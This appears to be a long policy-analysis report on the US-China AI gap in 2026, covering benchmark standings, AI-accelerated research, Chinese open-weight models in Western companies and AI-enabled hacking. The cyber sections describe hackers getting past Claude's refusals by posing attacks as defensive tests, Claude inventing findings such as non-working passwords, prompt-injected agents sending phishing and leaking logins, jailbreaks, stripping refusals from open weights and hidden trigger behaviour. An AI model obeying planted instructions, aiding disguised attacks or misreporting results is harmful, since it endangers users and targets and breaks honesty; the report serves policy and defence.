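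K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, though far less than Fable 5 at $2.75. Other companies caught up as well as Moonshot. Between early June and mid-July, the number of labs with a model above 50 points rose from two to six, and two of the newcomers, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, were American.

### The record-low gaps

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said in July that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, but one way of measuring the lead does put it at weeks. Fable 5 took first place on the Intelligence Index on 9 June and was the first model to score above K3's 57. K3 came out 37 days later, so by this measure the lag was about five weeks.

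The same dates affect the argument about distillation. Moonshot's Randy Xian had said that Anthropic released Fable 5 only 15 days before K3. But Fable 5 was already on the index on 9 June and was unavailable a week later, so it probably returned, rather than first appeared, on 1 July. Moonshot could have begun collecting Fable 5's answers five weeks before launching K3, not two.

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put China's AI gap with the US at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The figure seems to come from LiveBench, a public collection of tests. GLM-5.2 had taken first place in its agentic coding tests, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. In October Bloomberg Intelligence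 lowered its estimate to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

A shortfall in scores does not translate directly into months or years behind. If the best American model solves 97 percent of a set of tasks and the best Chinese model solves 94 percent, the shortfall is about 3 percent, however long it took to learn the last few tasks. The shortfall also shrinks as a test becomes too easy for both models. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA-Diamond from its index in September because the test had become too easy.

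*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the 3 percent figure and an estimate by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University that China was two to three months behind. It also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, who said that Chinese models remained weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. The next round of tests put more weight on both skills, among others.

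### The standings in December

American labs had started to pull away before the October estimate appeared. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 63 points. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the score of the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of the cost per task. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to its index about a week later.

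Chinese companies also released new models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, and that Alibaba claimed the model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. MiniMax-M4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 appeared around the start of December.

These are the Intelligence Index scores at four dates. The late October scores are calculated back from the later ones, using the changes that the Chinese business site Huxiu reported.

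| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 (open-weight only) | 16 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| Late October | 5 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 6 December | 5.0.2 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The December scores come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models leading again?"), an essay by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had 62 points, and K3.1 Pro was in twelfth place. Two days later MiniMax-M4 also had 47 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* ("Chinese models all fall out of the top 10, has the US-China AI gap widened again?") (2026). The ranking makes Chinese models look further behind than they were, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filled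 the top ten with several models each.

Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage on this test. GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01. Huxiu points out that Chinese companies remained strong in video generation, small models that run on a user's device, and industrial uses, none of which the index measures.

Estimates of the lag in months changed less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test (23 September) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (16 October). Its last general estimate for open-weight models, four months, dates from May, before K3. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) put the lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. A lag of six to nine months seems reasonable for the end of the year, close to the upper half of the spring range.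 The five-week lag in July now looks like a brief exception.

### Why the gap widened

The new index accounts for part of the change. Version 5, introduced in late October, gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that developers have not seen and 55 percent to complex tasks in which a model works as an agent. Qi notes that K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the previous version. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points after Version 5 was introduced, as new models raised the best American score by seven points and the best Chinese score by one in little more than a month. The gap's nine-point increase between July and late October reflects both new models and new tests, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

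Qi thinks the harder tests are fairer because customers increasingly want models that can work alone for hours. That is a good argument for the new index, but it doesn't explain well why Chinese models fell behind, since K3 had done well on long private tasks in July.

Compute is a more basic cause. An agent learns by trying a task in a simulated software environment, often for hours, and learning from the result, so this kind of reinforcement learning uses far more compute per lesson than training on mathematics problems. DeepSeek's savings in pretraining do not remove that need. Huxiu cites an estimate that one American lab, apparently OpenAI, has computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. That is far above Parrack's ratio of 3.5 for leading labs, presumably because DeepSeek is much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. The November rule on renting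 chips abroad cannot have caused the autumn gap, however, because it took effect nearly four weeks after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro.

Qi also blames tighter limits on distillation. As American models improved, rivals used to be able to distil better models from them, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to stop this. The timing is consistent with Qi's explanation, but nobody has shown that the new defences work, and Chinese companies have not disclosed how much they relied on distillation. If Ball is right that distillation did not produce K3, losing access to it would explain only part of what followed.

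Cloutier and colleagues see the gap as widening and narrowing in a cycle. A leading lab develops a new kind of ability and jumps ahead, then others work out the method and catch up. They find that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but about five to six months to match the first good agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By this account, the autumn of 2026 may be the start of another cycle, and the fall from 16 points to three in June and July shows how quickly a single release can narrow the gap. But they measure the time needed to match the first model of each kind, and by the time GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, Anthropic had already released Fable 5.

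### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining explanation is that American labs now use their models to build better ones. Engineers use the term recursive self-improvement for the extreme form of this, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. The average OpenAI researcher's AI agents now do 5.7 working days' worth of tasks per day, up from half a day's worth.

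The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

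METR treats both numbers as uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in August, saying publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

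This acceleration does not easily explain the gap. Anthropic's faster progress began in October 2025, yet Chinese labs came closest in July 2026. Either they were also speeding up, by copying American models or using their own, or that summer's tests overstated their capabilities. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with some acceleration elsewhere. The loop may therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

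### How a lead of months could grow

On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Epoch AI's long-run average lag of seven months equals about eight points. If the leader now speeds up by METR's factor of 1.9, to about 27 points a year, the follower has three possible paths.

| What the follower does | Gap after one year | Lag after one year | Gap after two years | Lag after two years |
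|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up at the same moment | 8 points | 4 months | 8 points | 4 months |
| Speeds up on reaching the level at which the leader did | 16 points | 7 months | 16 points | 7 months |
| Never speeds up | 21 points | 9 months | 33 points | 15 months |

In the second case, the gap in points doubles although the follower is no further behind in time. Part of the widening on indices like Artificial Analysis's could have the same cause, since a fixed lag in months amounts to more points when the frontier advances faster. The lag in months grows only if the follower gets less help from AI than the leader did at the same level.

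Measuring a lead in months can also understate it. If the leader in the third case doubled its speed again in the second year, the gap would reach 60 points, but the lag would still be 15 months, because the follower would only just have reached a level that the leader passed in its first year.

A shortage of compute could keep a follower in the third case. An AI researcher that proposes ten times as many experiments is of little use to a lab without the chips to run them. The leader may also keep its best model for its own staff, so that rivals cannot use it for research or distil it. Qi expects less knowledge to leak out of the leading lab and more improvement to happen inside it, with each effect reinforcing the other, but adds that nobody has yet shown a lasting difference in speed.

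Several things could slow the loop or spread its benefits. Coding is only part of research. If half a researcher's time goes on coding and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, applies standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have somewhat more than doubled a researcher's output, but says that colleagues disagree. Even that gain need not double the speed of progress, because training runs still take weeks and useful ideas may become harder to find. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's report as showing that no such bottleneck has appeared yet, but the redactions make this hard to check.

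Chinese labs also use their models to help build better ones. An early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. K3 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on PostTrain Bench, which tests how well a model can refine other models. A model this capable can speed up a Chinese lab's research too, if the lab has enough chips. Methods also spread between labs. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that its rivals could use what it has learned.

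### Unreleased models

Public rankings compare only the models that companies have released. According to Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in January 2026, gave it to its own staff in February and showed a preview to selected partners in April. Fable 5 was released to the public in June, and Cloutier and colleagues treat it as the general release of Mythos. If they are right, K3's lag grows from five weeks to about five months when measured from Anthropic's internal use of Mythos in February.

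The correction cannot simply be added to every estimate, because Moonshot also had K3 before the public did, though it has not said for how long. Such delays are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. The public gap understates the American lead only if American labs hold models back for longer than Chinese labs do, or if their unreleased models are a larger step forward.

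Both seem likely. American labs delayed Mythos and some other models because of their hacking ability. Chinese labs, which need to win users and have published strong models quickly, probably wait less. Anthropic has said it has internal models better than Mythos. Axios reported on 24 November that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted they could release them safely. Labs can use these internal models to speed up the next round of research, so the hidden part of the lead matters most for the loop.

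Much less is known about China. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and Chinese companies disclose little about what they use internally. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have more compute than the startups, keep some of their best models closed. A company that expected new American restrictions would also have a reason to conceal its progress. Because China is short of chips, it is unlikely to have a secret model far ahead of the American ones, but it could have one well ahead of K3.1 Pro.

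## 2025 and 2026: Chinese open-weight models in Western companies

Chinese labs can take customers from American ones without matching the best American models, because many companies use AI for work that a slightly weaker model does well enough. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for tasks that would gain little from a model with better scores in competition mathematics. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

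### Price, customisation and control

In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 $4.81. The comparison comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software, which Beijing tries to overcome by subsidising access to models. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have also offered cloud companies up to half off their electricity bills. Open weights push prices down further because any hosting company can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run.

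A company that has the weights can also train the model further on its own data. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, so it did not have to do the long and expensive pretraining itself.

Companies that run a model on machines they control can keep their customers' data to themselves, and the developer cannot raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. Small models are much easier to run this way. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and answering questions would take additional memory.

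### How widely companies use them

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Luong reports that developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen by March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional investigation's figure that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the year to November 2026. But downloads are a poor guide to use, because a programmer who tries a model once counts as much as a company that serves all its customers from a single download.

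Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, is a closer measure of actual use. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60 percent of the tokens Americans requested there in August 2026. The volume going to Chinese models had grown sevenfold since March, according to Sacra's investor profile *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

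OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Developers who use only Claude or GPT usually buy from Anthropic or OpenAI directly, and TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's language-model traffic at only 1 to 2 percent in February. OpenRouter's data also exclude companies that run models themselves. Chinese labs have clearly won much of the open-weight market, but nobody knows their share of all commercial use.

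### Were they still cheaper in late 2026?

The size of the discount depends on whether one compares price per token or cost per task. Most of the following comparisons are based on figures from CAISI and Artificial Analysis. They use different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

| Date | Chinese model | American model | Basis | Chinese cost as a share of American cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
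| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | A model of similar ability | Task | About 150% |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Token | 25% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Solved task | 47% to 141% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Task | 90% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Task | 34% |
| December 2026 | GLM-5.4 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Task | About 500% |

A model that charges a quarter as much per token but needs four times as many tokens saves the customer nothing. Failures also add to the cost. If each attempt costs $1 and the model succeeds half the time, each solved task costs $2 on average, and someone also has to spend time noticing the failures. CAISI's May comparison left out the cost of failures because it covered only tasks that both models had solved.

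According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the browser maker Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed one on the Intelligence Index at 60 percent of the price, and two points behind Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy. By December, however, GLM-5.4 was weaker and more expensive per task than GPT-6.2 Sol. This is only one comparison, and GLM-5.4 was not the best Chinese model, but it shows that customers with difficult tasks could no longer assume that the Chinese option was cheaper.

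When summarising a support call, however, any competent model will write a similar paragraph from the same transcript, so the price per token largely determines the cost. Nathan Lambert predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that open models will win a growing share of such repetitive work, while closed models will dominate where users keep bringing new problems. The December prices are consistent with this division, although American labs also sell small, cheap models that can compete for the repetitive work.

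### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026) compares the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying that equipment after a House committee warned about it in 2012, because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove, because anyone can copy, adapt and rename them without disclosing where they came from.

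Composer 2 is their best example. The public learned that Anysphere had built it on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified the base model. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, is a more mixed example. It told the investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

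The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. These restrictions would leave most private use legal. The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, from which Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot.

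Much of the criticism came before the report and concerned harsher measures. In July, nearly 200 startups and other companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator, had asked Donald Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked instead for targeted safeguards, which is close to what the chairmen proposed. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese experts called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The startups depend on cheap models and the Global Times is a state newspaper, but the point about costs is hard to dispute.

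Lambert makes the more practical objection that if Washington banned powerful open models, another country could train and release them, since training a model close to the frontier is cheap compared with deploying one widely. The models would still reach American users, but with less oversight. The think tank CNAS (2026) opposes both a ban and inaction. It wants the government to gather evidence on the risks of Chinese models and act directly to weaken China's AI developers.

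### Which risks disappear when a company runs the model itself

Data security is the simplest case. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app or online service sends their questions to DeepSeek, and the Chinese government can demand data from Chinese companies. If an American company runs a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, its data need not go to China. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* that the risk depends on who "owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. The chairmen partly agree, saying that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk. The risk remains for customers who do not know where their supplier runs its models.

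Political censorship is partly in the weights, so a company that downloads the model gets the censorship too. In CAISI's tests of September 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This matters a good deal if a model answers schoolchildren's questions about Taiwan, but little if it summarises complaints about food deliveries. Further training can reduce the problem if the company knows which topics to check.

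Another remaining risk is weak resistance to malicious instructions. An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across text planted by an attacker, such as an instruction to send the user's password to a certain address. CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than agents using American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, a phrasing that gets around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results are more than a year old and may not apply to the models of late 2026. Companies can also limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do, for example by allowing it only to read transcripts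 and write summaries.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. A developer could in principle train a model to act normally until a particular word or situation appears. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, and nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read a program's code. The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Running the model locally does not remove this defect, but it is not evidence of sabotage, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could have made its work worse whenever they came up.

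The chairmen also warn that attackers can download the same weights, but attackers can do so whether or not American companies use the models.

### How costly would dependence be?

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes a more commercial version of the comparison with Huawei, in which Chinese companies give the weights away, sell products and services around them, and profit from the resulting dependence. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a similar strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Airbnb and DoorDash do not fit this description well, since neither has paid a Chinese developer anything. A company that bought Alibaba's cloud services to go with its Qwen model would be more exposed to such dependence.

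Unlike a supplier of network equipment, a model's developer cannot stop a customer from using a copy it already has, but it can stop releasing new models. A company that has built its products around one family of models would then have to switch or keep using a model that falls further behind every month. The chairmen point out that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Alibaba, which makes the models Airbnb uses, did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max in November.

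The Chinese government could also intervene. Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July the government was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals.

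Even so, the Huawei comparison seems too strong for most companies. Carriers had to send workers to remove equipment from towers, while DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. The comparison works better for products like Composer 2, because their buyers cannot plan to replace a model they do not know is there.

### American open models and the money for training

In July the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not listed any company over distillation. It describes an emerging policy of technical defences, support for American competitors and limits on government purchases. Listing a developer would not by itself stop Americans from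 using its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025.

The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the chairmen used, behind six Chinese ones. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers that release weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

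Lambert expects the United States to start regaining ground in open models in early 2027, and cites Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and the startup Arcee AI. Google and Nvidia can afford to give models away because they make their money elsewhere, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them. Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to do so because they make their money by selling access to their models. People in China could also download any American open model strong enough to displace Qwen.

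Cheap models threaten the revenue that helps frontier labs pay for training. OpenRouter keeps about 5 percent of what its customers spend, and Sacra reports that OpenRouter's earnings per token fell by about 60 percent as customers moved easier tasks to cheaper models. After such a fall, total spending drops unless customers use at least 2.5 times as many tokens. Total spending on OpenRouter has still risen, and the company's revenue nearly tripled over the four months to July 2026, growing by 29 percent a month. However, much of the new spending may have gone to companies that host Chinese models.

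There is little sign so far that this competition has slowed American training, since the American lead grew in the autumn, after use of Chinese models surged. The American labs also have richer backers. Luong cites one estimate that China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and another that Chinese spending was as high as $98 billion. Both figures are far below what the largest American technology companies spent.

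Low prices may do more damage to the Chinese labs. The chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also says it is uncertain whether their business strategies are viable in the long term. Lambert expects them to run short of money before the American labs do, possibly by the end of 2026, and thinks the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Beijing could prevent this by paying for the training itself, and Chinese labs could then keep undercutting American ones without making a profit.

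## November 2025 to December 2026: cyberattack and cyberdefence

Hackers who work for the Chinese government can use American models without waiting for Chinese ones to catch up. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group, which it called Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the hackers got around this by presenting the attacks as defensive tests.

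Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic published no evidence for its claim that the Chinese state was behind the group, and it campaigns for tighter restrictions on China. Its account of the misuse is easier to believe, since few companies would make up a story about their own product being used to attack governments.

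The American lead did not protect the victims, but using Claude exposed the hackers because Anthropic could examine their requests. Over the following ten days, Anthropic closed their accounts and notified victims. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this kind of detection. In September 2025, such a group would have had to use a much weaker model, and CAISI had just found DeepSeek's best model well behind the American ones at hacking. As open-weight models improve, attackers sacrifice less hacking ability to avoid detection.

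### Claude Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, one of the partners, fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

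The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British government, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, completed it too. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and the older GPT-5.4 52.4 percent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Anthropic's lead over its main American competitor had therefore lasted only weeks. OpenAI also restricted some access, offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, only to vetted experts (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*).

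UK AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A follower seven months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's if the doubling time is eight months, but only about a third as long if it is 4.7 months.

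### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and days before it was due to release the weights. CAISI (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets towards exploiting a flaw in software. Each of its 41 tasks is based on a real flaw in part of Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

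The other test was The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack). The model starts with access to the network, which has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
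| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, on average | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American ExploitBench average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 trails the American models in all the results, and the difference in code execution is far too large to be due to chance. The complete runs are weaker evidence because K3 succeeded in one of only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

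The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore exaggerates how much more useful the American models would be to an ordinary criminal, who would first have to get past their safeguards.

The Last Ones was also easier than a real network. It had no security software and nobody watching for intruders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. K3's one complete run shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gives it initial access, but reveals little about how it would do against a bank with a security team.

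The Chinese model K3 achieved a complete run about three months after the American model Mythos Preview, which was the first model to do so. K3 was less reliable than the best American models.

Reliability matters less when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 percent after ten attempts and 90 percent after 22. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the probability calculation suits an unmonitored network. On a monitored one, a failed attempt can alert defenders, who may stop the attacker before the 22nd attempt.

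The same study puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. UK AISI could not tell whether the model stalled there because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. UK AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

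### The defender's window

UK AISI calls this lag preparation time. While only the leading labs have a model that can find certain flaws, they can help defenders repair those flaws before attackers have a comparable model. A lead of L months protects a system only if

time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it ≤ L

Suppose the lead is six months, and defenders need one month to find a flaw and another to write the fix. Users then have four months to install it. If half of the remaining users do so each month, about 6 percent of users are still exposed when attackers catch up. With a lead of four months, 25 percent are. A hospital that cannot switch off an old machine to update it gets no benefit from the lead.

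AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to find and fix software flaws. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Richard Horne, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Millions of organisations still have to install the fixes, and most of them have no frontier model and no spare staff. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also considers deploying the fixes the remaining hard part.

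More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies said organisations had months to prepare. Some of the signatories sell security products or the models behind them, but in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain and three other countries, had also given a timeframe of months.

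Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Turning a fix into a working attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do it on its own for eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes and eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

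Epoch AI had found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models at hacking, but it was good enough for this task. Once an open-weight model can turn fixes into attacks, the American lead gives users no extra time after a fix becomes public. Users' safety then depends on how quickly the software maker delivers the update and how quickly they install it. Software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. Firefox is one of the easier cases because it updates itself on most computers.

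### How open weights end the window

A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer block attackers or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests still helps a little, but anyone who has the weights can usually remove the refusals with further training. UK AISI met little resistance from safeguards when it tested recent open-weight models, and its researchers easily overcame DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals.

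CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Criminals took an interest within weeks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing that month how easily they could get around the model's safeguards.

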